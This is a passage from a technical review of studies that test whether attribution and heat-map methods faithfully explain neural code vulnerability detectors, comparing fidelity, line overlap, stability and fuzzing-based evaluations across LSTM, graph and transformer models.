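Some of these differences probably come from using accuracy as the measure. ReVeal's precision and recall imply that about 18% of its test functions were vulnerable. If deletions had removed only evidence of flaws, so that ReVeal labeled every function safe, its accuracy would have fallen by about 3 percentage points, from 84.7% to 81.5%. Removing CAM's top nodes reduced accuracy much more, which is possible only if it made ReVeal flag many safe functions. CAM may have found the evidence that those functions were safe. But random deletions had a similar, weaker effect, so ReVeal may simply tend to flag graphs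 with missing nodes.

A detector that labels every function vulnerable gets an F1 score of about 67% on balanced data, and Devign's was 68.6%. A deletion could therefore destroy everything Devign had learned and leave its F1 score almost unchanged.

The eight methods that tied at 0.10 on ReVeal also had identical robustness scores and almost identical sparsity, at 0.14 or 0.15. Sparsity is high when a method gives most nodes scores near zero. If every node had exactly the same score, sparsity would be about 0.13 at the intervals that Ganz and colleagues used. These methods probably gave most nodes nearly equal scores, so tiny differences decided which nodes counted as the top 10%. CAM's sparsity was just as low, but its ranking still beat random.

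Despite the deletion results, Ganz and colleagues recommended GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating flaws. These methods gave sparser explanations and put more weight on control-flow and data-flow edges, which an analyst would want to follow. SmoothGrad, the best method on BGNN4VD by deletion, gave high scores only to syntax-tree edges. The recommendation is therefore based on plausibility. If a detector relied on syntax, SmoothGrad's explanation would be more faithful.

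They also credited graph-specific methods with higher contrastivity, which measures how much the types of the top nodes differ between vulnerable and safe code. Random scores scored even higher on two of the three detectors, reaching 0.40 on ReVeal against 0.35 for GNN-LRP, the best attribution method. Randomly selected nodes reflect any differences between the vulnerable and safe programs, so high contrastivity does not show that a method has found what the model uses. Very low values were more informative, because the methods that had them gave most of their relevance to syntax-tree roots, even though deleting those roots had little effect.

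### Recurrent detectors on synthetic and real code

Cheng and colleagues tested five methods on three recurrent detectors and five on four graph detectors, ten in total, counting DeepLIFT once for each group. Of the recurrent detectors, TokenLSTM processes a whole function with a bidirectional LSTM, VulDeePecker processes a slice of a program in the same way, and SySeVR replaces the LSTM with gated recurrent units.

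Each detector learned from two collections of C and C++ code. Most detectors had F1 scores above 90% on SARD, a set of largely synthetic test programs, but did much worse on the other collection, which contained real functions with publicly reported flaws. Cheng and colleagues explained only vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly flagged.

For each method, they measured fidelity, here the fall in the predicted probability after altering the top tokens. They also measured line coverage, the share of the tokens in the relevant lines that a method ranked at the top. A shortened SARD example shows which lines they considered relevant (comments added):

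```cpp
char *data = new char[50];           // the patch changes 50 to 100
memset(data, 'A', 50 - 1);           // and here
data[50 - 1] = '\0';                 // and here
char dest[100];
memset(dest, 'C', 100 - 1);
dest[100 - 1] = '\0';
memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest));   // reads past the end of data
```

The last line triggers the flaw but is the same in the patched version. To tell the two versions apart, a detector has to use the first three lines, which Cheng and colleagues call fixing lines. The table gives fidelity and coverage of the fixing lines for the top seven tokens on synthetic code. The bottom row gives the coverage a method would reach if all seven tokens were on fixing lines.

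| Method | TokenLSTM fidelity | TokenLSTM coverage | SySeVR fidelity | SySeVR coverage | VulDeePecker fidelity | VulDeePecker coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
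| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Best possible | | 0.85 | | 0.86 | | 0.83 |

All five methods had far higher fidelity than random tokens, which is the clearest positive result for attribution on recurrent code models. LRP scored only slightly higher than gradient times input, so its special rule for gates made little difference in this test. LIME's strong results are less surprising because it fits its scores to the effects of removing tokens. DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity, consistent with the earlier finding that it approximates Integrated Gradients poorly in networks with gates.

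On real code, removing the seven tokens that LRP ranked highest lowered TokenLSTM's predicted probability by only 0.16, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. The tokens LRP chose mattered far more than average, but most of the predicted probability remained without them. Real functions may contain the same evidence in several places, and seven tokens are a small part of a long function. Low fidelity on real code is therefore not enough to show that LRP missed the most important tokens.

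### Why fidelity and line coverage diverge

On TokenLSTM and SySeVR, SHAP and DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity but the highest coverage. The mismatch between fidelity and coverage was larger on real code, where LRP covered 4% of the tokens in TokenLSTM's fixing lines, compared with 5% for random tokens, although its fidelity was many times higher than random.

Graph detectors gave similar results. GradCAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines on one of them, DeepWuKong, but the other four methods usually covered fewer than random nodes did. DeepLIFT had the highest fidelity on DeepWuKong and ReVeal but covered fewer triggering lines than random nodes did on both.

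Cheng and colleagues concluded that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. Fidelity does not measure whether an explanation points to the flaw. But if a detector relies on irrelevant tokens, a faithful heat map has to highlight them, so high fidelity with low coverage is expected.

Their other experiments suggest that the detectors did rely on such tokens. The researchers repaired 100 vulnerable functions from each part of SARD in unfamiliar ways, for example by shrinking `dest` instead of enlarging `data`. The seven detectors correctly labeled only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their results on the usual patches.

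Cheng and colleagues also found an accidental clue in DeepWuKong's data. Preprocessing replaced variable names with numbered placeholders, but sometimes gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and patched versions. When they changed the numbering in one such pair, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions. A heat map that highlighted a placeholder such as `VAR1` could therefore have correctly shown what the model used, even if it looked useless to an analyst.

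A third experiment altered one to three randomly chosen tokens or nodes at a time. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the changes that reversed its prediction touched neither the fixing nor the triggering lines. These percentages need to be compared with chance, because most of a function lies outside those lines. If 80% of the tokens are outside them and a detector is equally sensitive to every token, about 80% of the single-token changes that reverse its prediction would also be outside them.

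The deletion measure also has faults. When Cheng and colleagues tested graph detectors on real code, keeping a few random nodes and blanking the rest was often enough to preserve the prediction, so passing a sufficiency test meant little. On a set of SARD functions, masking the node that GNNExplainer ranked first lowered the probability by 0.90 in IVDetect, a detector whose nodes represent whole statements, but masking the top seven lowered it by only 0.57. Masking the six additional statements partly restored the prediction, either because they had counted against it or because IVDetect responds erratically to missing statements.

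### Retraining on matched pairs

Cheng and colleagues also retrained TokenLSTM, ReVeal and IVDetect on pairs of vulnerable and patched SARD functions. They chose pairs with equal line counts so that the two versions differed mainly in the fixing lines. If the retrained detectors relied more on those lines, a good attribution method should give them higher scores.

As expected, masking all the fixing lines lowered TokenLSTM's predicted probability by 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the original detector. The share of fixing-line tokens in the top seven rose from 0.23 to 0.29 for LRP and from 0.21 to 0.34 for SHAP, but fell slightly for DeepLIFT, from 0.23 to 0.21. The increases for LRP and SHAP are modest evidence that the scores respond to what a recurrent model has learned.

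The result for ReVeal is harder to interpret. GradCAM's coverage of the fixing lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and GNN-LRP's and DeepLIFT's also rose, but the effect of masking those lines fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15. Cheng and colleagues trusted the three attribution methods and concluded that ReVeal now relied more on the fixing lines. They may be right, but they inferred this from the scores, so their conclusion cannot also be evidence that the scores are faithful.

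LRP's fidelity on TokenLSTM fell from 0.76 to 0.50 after retraining, although its coverage improved. The original and retrained detectors may respond differently to missing tokens, so the fall does not show that LRP became less accurate.

### How far the methods agree

If attribution methods agreed, it would matter less which one a developer used. *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement among six methods on four GNN-based vulnerability detectors: DeepWuKong, Devign, IVDetect and ReVeal. Five were the ones Cheng and colleagues later used on graphs. The sixth, SubgraphX, searches for a connected group of nodes that is important to the prediction.

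They compared the top-scored nodes $P_1$ and $P_2$ from two methods with the formula

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\,|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1| + |P_2|},$$

which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with nothing in common. The average similarity between each method and the other five stayed below 35% on every detector, even when each method selected 20% of the nodes. On ReVeal it stayed below 25%. Two random selections of 20% would have an expected similarity of 20%, so the methods agreed little more than chance on ReVeal.

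The methods measure different things, so such low agreement does not prove that any particular method is wrong, but it does mean that a developer cannot substitute one method's heat map for another's.

The detectors were also weak. Their F1 scores ranged from 62% to 65%, and only a little over half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable. Hu and colleagues trained them on vulnerable functions and safe versions of the same functions. If the test data had equal numbers of each, labeling every function vulnerable would have given a higher F1 score, about 67%. A method can still explain a weak detector faithfully, but there is no reason to expect that explanation to resemble a security expert's.

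An example from the study shows how easily a measure of correctness can overrate a method. All six methods explained Devign's detection of a buffer overflow in an image-processing function. Each listed the line that the patch changed, so each was fully correct by one of the study's measures. But DeepLIFT listed 11 of the 12 lines that the methods listed between them, and GNNExplainer listed seven lines, only two of which were among the five that connected the flaw's cause to its effect.

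Over the whole dataset, GradCAM and DeepLIFT were best at finding the relevant lines, and PGExplainer and SubgraphX were worst. This conflicts with Ganz and colleagues' advice to use PGExplainer for locating flaws. They based that advice on sparsity and the types of edges highlighted, without comparing the highlighted nodes with known vulnerable lines.

### Stability and renaming

Hu and colleagues also tested stability by retraining each detector with slightly different settings and comparing the explanations of the two versions. The F1 scores of each pair were within five percentage points of each other. On three of the detectors, about 80% of the nodes SubgraphX selected were the same for both versions. GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged below 40%, although GNNExplainer reached 100% on IVDetect.

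They counted high stability in a method's favor because users may distrust a method that explains similar models differently. But two models can be similarly accurate and use different evidence. The second version of Devign had four rounds of message passing instead of six, so those rounds could no longer carry information between nodes six edges apart. If the original detector had used such information, a faithful explanation would have had to change.

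Hu and colleagues suggest that the more stable methods are less sensitive to the model and focus more on the input. This calls for caution because a method that ignored the model entirely would be perfectly stable. SubgraphX's 80% would be more informative if reported with its overlap with an untrained detector. GNNExplainer's perfect score on IVDetect needs the same check, because the method starts from random values and the two versions had embeddings of different lengths.

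Ganz and colleagues measured a related property by deleting random edges from a graph and comparing the top 10% of nodes before and after. Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.71 to 0.72 on all three detectors, while random attributions scored 0.07 or 0.08. GNN-LRP scored only 0.13 on Devign and 0.22 on BGNN4VD. But GNN-LRP assigns relevance to paths along edges, so its attributions should change when edges are deleted, if the detector uses those edges.

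An attribution method can be stable without being informative. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, attention rollout was highly stable on a vision transformer, but its maps were nearly flat and did not locate anything.

Renaming variables is potentially a fairer test because it leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Hu and colleagues made altered copies of each vulnerable function, starting with a copy in which only the variable names were new. They then applied up to 15 kinds of edits, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops and inserting junk code. They kept only functions whose copies the detector still flagged. With 20% of nodes selected, the overlap with the original explanation was as follows:

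| Method | Variables renamed | All 15 kinds of edits |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | just over 60% | over 35% |
| GNNExplainer | under 25% | under 10% |

No method reached 61% overlap, even when renaming was the only change. PGExplainer did best, probably because it learns one rule for the whole dataset instead of starting again on every function. GNNExplainer's overlap was close to the 20% expected from random selections. Its random starting values may explain part of this low overlap, and running it twice on each original function would show how much.

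A changed explanation may also be correct, since a model may respond to the names themselves, as CodeBERT did with `av_fft_init`. Even when a detector gives the same label after renaming, it may be relying on different tokens. Recording the predicted probability as well would make the test more informative. A large change in probability would suggest that the model had responded to the names, while a change in the heat map without a change in probability would be more suspicious.

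### Transformers

The most direct recent comparison for transformers is Roy, Roy and Roy's *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (2026). They tested a new method, CoScoreX, and six established ones on four transformers, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. CoScoreX scores tokens by combining information about semantically similar examples with information from the opposite class, which for a vulnerability detector would be safe code.

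Roy and colleagues describe CoScoreX's fidelity as competitive and stable across models and tasks. It did best on sufficiency, finding small groups of tokens that largely preserved the prediction. They acknowledge that the method depends on its embeddings, that their datasets were similar to each other, and that masking tokens tests only part of faithfulness. Random nodes often passed the equivalent sufficiency test on the graph detectors, so it is important to compare CoScoreX's results with those for random tokens.

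Earlier work on transformers mostly described attention. Mohammadkhani and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to summarize Java methods, then measured attention per token for different kinds of token. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one:

| | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to names | 63.3% | 64.5% |
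| Attention to structure | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Other tokens | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| BLEU score | 17.65 | 5.3 |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT distributed their attention across kinds of token in nearly the same way, but GraphCodeBERT's summaries were far worse. Averages over kinds of token therefore cannot show whether a model has learned to summarize code. Two models could both attend mostly to names, for example, while one focused on informative names and the other on irrelevant ones. GraphCodeBERT gave structure a slightly smaller share of its attention than CodeBERT did, both on summarization and on translation from Java to C#, although Mohammadkhani and colleagues reported that it attends more to structure, in keeping with its training on data flow.

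Studies from 2025 use more advanced attribution methods, but some measure how well the scores match human expectations. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* applies attention, AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients to transformer detectors and compares the highlighted lines with the vulnerable ones. It finds that non-vulnerable lines consistently influenced the predictions. As with the recurrent detectors, this mismatch could come from the model or the scores.

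In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), annotators judged whether the token with the highest Integrated Gradients score could by itself explain how a model had identified a programming language. They agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.577 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the explanations were plausible, without testing whether they were faithful to what the model used.

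### Comparing the architectures

No large study has tested the same attribution methods on LSTMs, transformers and graph networks with the same code, labels and deletions. WheaCha's comparison of four models came closest to spanning architectures, but its models performed different tasks. The best-controlled comparison of recurrent and graph models is in the SARD functions that Cheng and colleagues used for retraining. The original versions of TokenLSTM, ReVeal and IVDetect all classified these functions well, and DeepLIFT was the one method that they applied to all three:

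| | TokenLSTM | ReVeal | IVDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on two types of flaw | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.91 and 0.97 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| What the test masks | tokens | code-graph nodes | statements |
| Fidelity, top 7 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Coverage of fixing lines, top 7 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

DeepLIFT's much better results on the graph detectors don't show that attribution works better on graph networks, because those results are measured in statements and the others in tokens. Masking seven statements removes far more code than masking seven tokens. Coverage is also affected, because a method needs only three statements to cover three short fixing lines but may need thirty tokens.

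Ranking methods within each detector avoids part of this problem. DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity of the five methods on TokenLSTM and the highest of the five on ReVeal and IVDetect, so a method that fails on an LSTM will not necessarily fail on a graph network. The comparison is imperfect because DeepLIFT was ranked against LIME, SHAP, LRP and gradient times input on TokenLSTM, but against four graph methods on ReVeal and IVDetect.

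Even two transformers can assign scores to different units. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) applies Integrated Gradients to models that identify a program's author. DeepSeek-Coder splits the name `addTwoNumbers` into four tokens and Code Llama splits it into three, which contributes to the differences between their top features. If both models gave the name a total score of 0.12, divided evenly, each of its tokens would score 0.03 in DeepSeek-Coder and 0.04 in Code Llama. Another token scoring 0.035 would then outrank the name's tokens only in DeepSeek-Coder. Adding up the scores of the name's tokens before ranking removes this difference.

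Summing scores over whole lines makes different tokenizers easier to compare but introduces another bias. In the line-level study of transformer detectors, a line's relevance is the sum of its tokens' scores. Attention weights are never negative, so a long line can rank first merely because it has many tokens. Signed scores can also cancel within a line, as they can within a token's embedding. Deletion tests on different architectures would be more comparable if they removed lines of similar length, or the same fraction of each program's source characters.

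All three studies of graph detectors include ReVeal, but the ReVeal networks were trained separately, and some of them may have learned to use very different evidence. ReVeal's F1 score was 58% on data from Chromium and Debian, 64% in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 91% or more on the SARD functions in the table. Differences in GradCAM's results across the studies could therefore come from the data and the networks' accuracy as well as from GradCAM itself.

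The recent image benchmark suggests that even large, matched experiments might not produce a simple rule for each architecture. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, was almost a hundred times less stable on one vision transformer than on a convolutional network, but on another transformer, which computes attention within small windows, it was as stable as ordinary GradCAM. Integrated Gradients did poorly on both convolutional networks and transformers, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.08 across the models on one test of faithfulness. Testing one LSTM, one transformer and one graph network would therefore be weak evidence of how the methods behave on each type in general.

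## Whether highlighted lines are the lines that matter in the program

Cheng and colleagues found that attribution methods with high fidelity often highlighted few of the lines that a security patch changed. Many studies nevertheless grade heat maps for vulnerability detectors by their overlap with such lines. An analyst looking for a flaw has good reason to care about this overlap. But it depends on both the detector and the attribution method, and a single score cannot separate their effects.

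### Two causes of low overlap

The table shows the overlap to expect in each case:

| | Detector relies on the vulnerable lines | Detector relies on other code |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful heat map | High | Low |
| Unfaithful heat map | Usually low | Usually low, but high by accident in some cases |

Low overlap therefore has two possible causes. High overlap is also ambiguous, because a method that highlighted every `memcpy` regardless of what the model did would score well on buffer overflows.

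Averaging the overlap between highlighted and vulnerable lines over many functions does not show whether low overlap comes from the detector or the attribution method. Suppose one detector relies on the vulnerable lines in 30% of functions, and its heat maps always show the lines it relies on. Another detector always relies on the vulnerable lines, but its heat maps show them in only 30% of functions. Apart from accidental matches, both have high overlap in 30% of functions, so distinguishing them requires separate evidence about the detector or the attribution method.

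### Which lines count as correct

Overlap also depends on the list of correct lines, which usually comes from a patch. Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth* (2023), discuss a flaw in the XML library Libxml2 that shows how arbitrary this can be (code shortened, comments added):

```c
int xmlStrlen(const xmlChar *str) {
    int len = 0;
    while (*str != 0) { str++; len++; }     // len overflows on a huge string
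    return len;
}

xmlChar *xmlStrncat(xmlChar *cur, const xmlChar *add, int len) {
    int size = xmlStrlen(cur);              // size is now negative
    // the patch adds: if (size < 0) return NULL;
    xmlChar *ret = xmlRealloc(cur, size + len + 1);  // too little memory
    memcpy(&ret[size], add, len);           // the program crashes here
    ret[size + len] = 0;
    return ret;
}
```

The error starts in `xmlStrlen`, the crash happens at `memcpy`, and the maintainers patched `xmlStrncat`. They could instead have changed the return type of `xmlStrlen`, which would have put the "correct" line in a different function. Their patch only adds code, so the vulnerable version contains no patched line to highlight.

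For patches that add lines, graders usually accept any statement that depends on those lines. Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, used this rule for their detector IVDetect and counted an explanation as correct if it contained at least one acceptable statement. With five statements per explanation, GNNExplainer was correct for 67% of functions and a gradient method for 59%. They gave no figure for random statements. If a function had 20 statements and four were acceptable, five chosen at random would include at least one acceptable statement 72% of the time.

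The results for single statements are much worse, at 5% for GNNExplainer and 1% for gradients. If the five-statement explanations include the top statement, even ordering GNNExplainer's five statements at random would put an acceptable one first at least 13% of the time. Li and colleagues also report using the patched statements as labels when training the explanations. Training on these labels could increase overlap without making the explanations describe the detector more accurately.

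Patches often contain unrelated changes as well. In *UNTRUSTVUL*, Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues (2025) started with 8,736 vulnerable functions from BigVul, a collection of open-source C and C++ code. They used a language model to check whether each change matched the published description of the flaw, and then sought confirmation from four static analyzers, which examine code without running it. Only 2,706 functions passed both checks. Line labels taken directly from patches are clearly noisy, although some of the labels that failed may be correct, since static analyzers miss many real flaws.

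### Testing the detector without a heat map

A detector is signal-aware if it relies on the vulnerability itself rather than on patterns that happen to accompany it. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this without attribution scores. They used delta debugging to shrink each correctly flagged function for as long as the detector still called it vulnerable. Every smaller version had to compile and contain either the original bug or no bug. They then checked, mainly with the static analyzer Infer, whether the final version still had the bug.

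Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts only those whose reduced version keeps the bug:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{signal-aware recall} = \frac{TP'}{TP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of vulnerable functions flagged, $FN$ the number missed and $TP'$ the number flagged whose bug survives the reduction. If a detector flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions and 58 keep their bug, recall is 95% and signal-aware recall is 58%.

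Suneja and colleagues tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on three datasets. Two were synthetic: s-bAbI, which contains generated programs with buffer overflows, and the Juliet test suite. The third came from open-source projects on GitHub. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of correct detections that survived without the bug:

| Dataset | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Survived without the bug |
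|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4% | 58.4% | 39% |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 95.9% | 59.6% | 38% |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.7% | 62.7% | 37% |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9% | 77.0% | 23% |
| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.6% | 76.0% | 23% |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.9% | 76.8% | 23% |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 54.9% | 46.2% | 16% |
| GitHub | Recurrent | 61.8% | 52.4% | 15% |
| GitHub | Graph | 69.8% | 60.8% | 13% |

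On s-bAbI, two of the three networks had ordinary recall above 95% but signal-aware recall below 60%. On Juliet, signal-aware recall stayed at 76% or 77%. The drop was smallest on real code, where the detectors were already poor, with accuracies of 57% to 60%.

These results are strong evidence that the detectors often didn't need the bug to be present to report one. Like SIVAND's reductions, they are weaker evidence about what the detectors used in the complete function.

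An example from Juliet also raises the question of what counts as the bug (shortened, comments added):

```cpp
wchar_t *data = new wchar_t[10];       // room for 10 characters
wchar_t source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;     // 11 characters
size_t i, sourceLen;
sourceLen = wcslen(source);
for (i = 0; i < sourceLen + 1; i++)
    data[i] = source[i];               // writes past the end of data
```

The convolutional network still classified this code as vulnerable when the loop was empty, so nothing was copied. Without the copy there is no overflow, so the detection counted against the network. But the reduced code still declared a buffer for 10 characters and a source of 11. A detector has to use those declarations if the safe version differs only in the size of the buffer, as in Cheng and colleagues' `memmove` example.

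Other features of the test favor the detectors. Delta debugging may stop before it reaches the smallest version, and a smaller one might have lost the bug, so Suneja and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds. The code also had to compile, which blocked many reductions. Delta debugging could not reduce 534 of the 3,775 Juliet functions that the convolutional network flagged correctly, 476 of them because they needed Windows headers on a Linux machine. An unreduced function still contains its bug, so these functions probably count as signal-aware.

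The compiler may also partly explain why the three networks' results are so similar, because it accepts the same reductions whichever network is under test. On Juliet, the average reduction was 38.8% for one network and 38.9% for the other two. The functions that passed the test were largely the same, with an overlap of 96.9%. Suneja and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the same quirks of the dataset.

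### Detection Alignment

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* proposes a measure of overlap called Detection Alignment. It adds up the token scores on each line and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. If $r_l$ is the result for line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other, then

$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

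This is a version of the Jaccard index (the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union) that allows partial membership. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a vulnerable function that the detector misses.

The experiments covered three transformer detectors: CodeBERT, CodeT5 and LineVul, which is based on CodeBERT and highlights suspicious lines by attention. The researchers handled the choice of attribution method by calculating the measure four times. All tests used BigVul functions, but some of the detectors had learned from Devign's training data instead:

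| Detector | Training data | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigVul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
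| CodeT5 | Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

Alignment was low with every method, and using absolute scores made little difference. The preprint attributes the low alignment to the detectors, but four methods can all have low overlap because each highlights different wrong lines. Low overlap across all four therefore does not establish what the detectors used. The preprint also notes that separate tests of attribution methods could help distinguish a misaligned model from a faulty explanation.

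The preprint gives no result for random scores, so it is also unclear how low these values are compared with chance. Consider a function of 20 lines, two of them vulnerable. If every line scored 0.5, the alignment would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is close to the values in the table. A heat map that gave both vulnerable lines 1 and every other line 0.3 would rank the vulnerable lines above all the others, but its alignment would be only 0.27. In a function of 50 lines, also with two vulnerable lines, the same scores would give an alignment of 0.12.

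Labeling every function in the test set vulnerable would give an F1 score of about 0.1, so the detectors trained on Devign had learned almost nothing that worked on BigVul. Yet their alignment was about as high as that of the detectors with F1 scores above 0.9. Alignment of around 0.1 may therefore be what uninformative highlighting gives on these functions. For 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions, the detectors also received only the first 510 tokens, so the heat maps could not highlight any vulnerable lines after that point.

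Researchers can infer a cause too quickly from a heat map. In one function with an unsafe `strcpy`, for example, CodeBERT's first-layer attention favored a later `memcpy`. The preprint notes that `memcpy` appears in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so the detector may have learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws. That is plausible, but researchers would also need to show that `memcpy` is less common in safe functions.

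### Flagging alerts with implausible highlights

UntrustVul tries to warn developers about misleading highlights when nobody yet knows where the flaw is. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call an alert untrustworthy if it correctly flags a vulnerable function but highlights irrelevant lines. Three transformer classifiers first vote on whether each highlighted line resembles lines from past vulnerabilities. The tool then checks whether the remaining lines lead to one of these through control or data flow. An alert's score is

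$$T = \sum_i \frac{s_i + h_i}{1 + d_i},$$

where $s_i$ is line $i$'s share of the highlighting, $d_i$ is the number of steps to the nearest suspicious-looking line, and $h_i$ is that line's share. For a line that itself looks suspicious, $d_i$ and $h_i$ are zero. Lines that lead to no suspicious line add nothing.

In one example, a function opens a file without checking whether a link has redirected it. LineVul flagged the function with nearly 100% confidence but gave the `fopen` line only 8% of the highlighting, while a logging call on a different branch received 45%. The `fopen` line adds 0.08 to the score, and the `if` statement that controls it, with a share of 6%, adds $(0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07$. The total of 0.15 is low, so the tool labels the alert untrustworthy. Confidence would not have revealed the problem, since it correlated only weakly with overlap across four detectors (between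 −0.19 and 0.11).

To evaluate the tool, Nguyen Tung and colleagues labeled an alert untrustworthy if the ordinary Jaccard index between its highlighted lines and the vulnerable ones was 0.5 or less. By this standard, 64% to 93% of alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The standard is strict because, when there are two vulnerable lines, an alert that highlights both of them and two other lines has an index of 2/4 and is labeled untrustworthy.

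UntrustVul's F1 scores were mostly between 82% and 91%, but if 90% of alerts are untrustworthy, labelling every alert untrustworthy gives an F1 score of 95%. A better measure is the chance that the tool ranks a random trustworthy alert above a random untrustworthy one. This ranged from 72% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the tool does detect a difference between them.

That difference concerns plausibility, as Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge. The tool's output does not show whether LineVul relied on the logging call or whether attention misrepresented what it used. Every alert in the evaluation was a correct detection, so a developer who discarded all the alerts labelled untrustworthy, which the researchers suggest as one option, would lose most of the real vulnerabilities the detectors had found.

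Changing the detector while keeping the attribution method the same can help separate the two causes. Nguyen Tung and colleagues retrained detectors on code with irrelevant lines inserted, to discourage them from relying on such lines. For UniXcoder, a transformer trained on BigVul, the F1 score for recognizing vulnerable functions in SARD rose from 0.14 to 0.59, but the average overlap between highlighted and labeled lines rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. The detector may still have relied on other code, or the highlights may have failed to show the improvement.

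### Crashes as local ground truth

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs in search of a crash, and a directed fuzzer steers those inputs toward chosen lines. Ganz and colleagues used a directed fuzzer to evaluate heat maps without relying on patches. For each flagged function, they aimed the fuzzer at the ten highest-scored lines for an hour. They then replayed each crash in a debugger that paused at the highlighted lines.

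They call the exact place where the program crashed "local ground truth", which is a fact about one run of the program. A crash proves that something is wrong, but a run without a crash does not prove the program is free of flaws, because the fuzzer may not have reached the flaw and many flaws do not cause crashes. The error may also have begun somewhere other than the crash site, as in the Libxml2 example. And since the fuzzer does not use the detector's output, a crash is no evidence of what the detector used.

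The experiments covered known flaws in Libxml2 and two other C libraries. The table shows how often execution reached the highlighted lines before a crash, and the average time from those lines to the crash:

| Source of highlighted lines | Lines reached | Time to crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
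| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

VulDeeLocator and LineVul are detectors that produce their own highlights. The random lines came from functions known to contain bugs, which makes them a demanding baseline. Every method beat the random lines on both measures, but most did so by only a few percentage points on the first. The first measure also gives higher scores to lines near the start of a function, since every run passes through them. The methods did less well on the rate at which the fuzzer found crashes, and on Libxml2 several did no better than random lines.

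In another test, SmoothGrad's highlights helped the fuzzer reproduce known crashes much faster. One crash took 2 minutes 41 seconds instead of 13 minutes 12 seconds. However, the baseline fuzzer had no target. Targeting random lines in the same function would have shown how much of the gain came from the highlights rather than from knowing which function to target.

Ganz and colleagues conclude that deletion tests can be misleading, and their Libxml2 example shows why these tests disagree with tests of how close the highlighted lines are to the crash. SmoothGrad highlighted `len++` and `return len` in `xmlStrlen`, and removing those lines made the graph detector ReVeal stop reporting a flaw. GNNExplainer highlighted the `xmlRealloc` line, which is closer to the crash, but removing it did not change ReVeal's prediction. Ganz and colleagues prefer GNNExplainer's explanation because it leads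 an analyst closer to the failure. The deletion results give more support to SmoothGrad's explanation of what ReVeal uses, although removing code may have made the input unlike the code ReVeal was trained on. SmoothGrad also highlighted the line where the integer overflow begins, so a measure based on the cause of the crash might have favored it.

Crash-based rankings do not show which method finds flaws best either. GradCAM was the weakest attribution method in the table but among the best in Hu and colleagues' comparison with known vulnerable lines.

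### Comparing models with programmers' eyes

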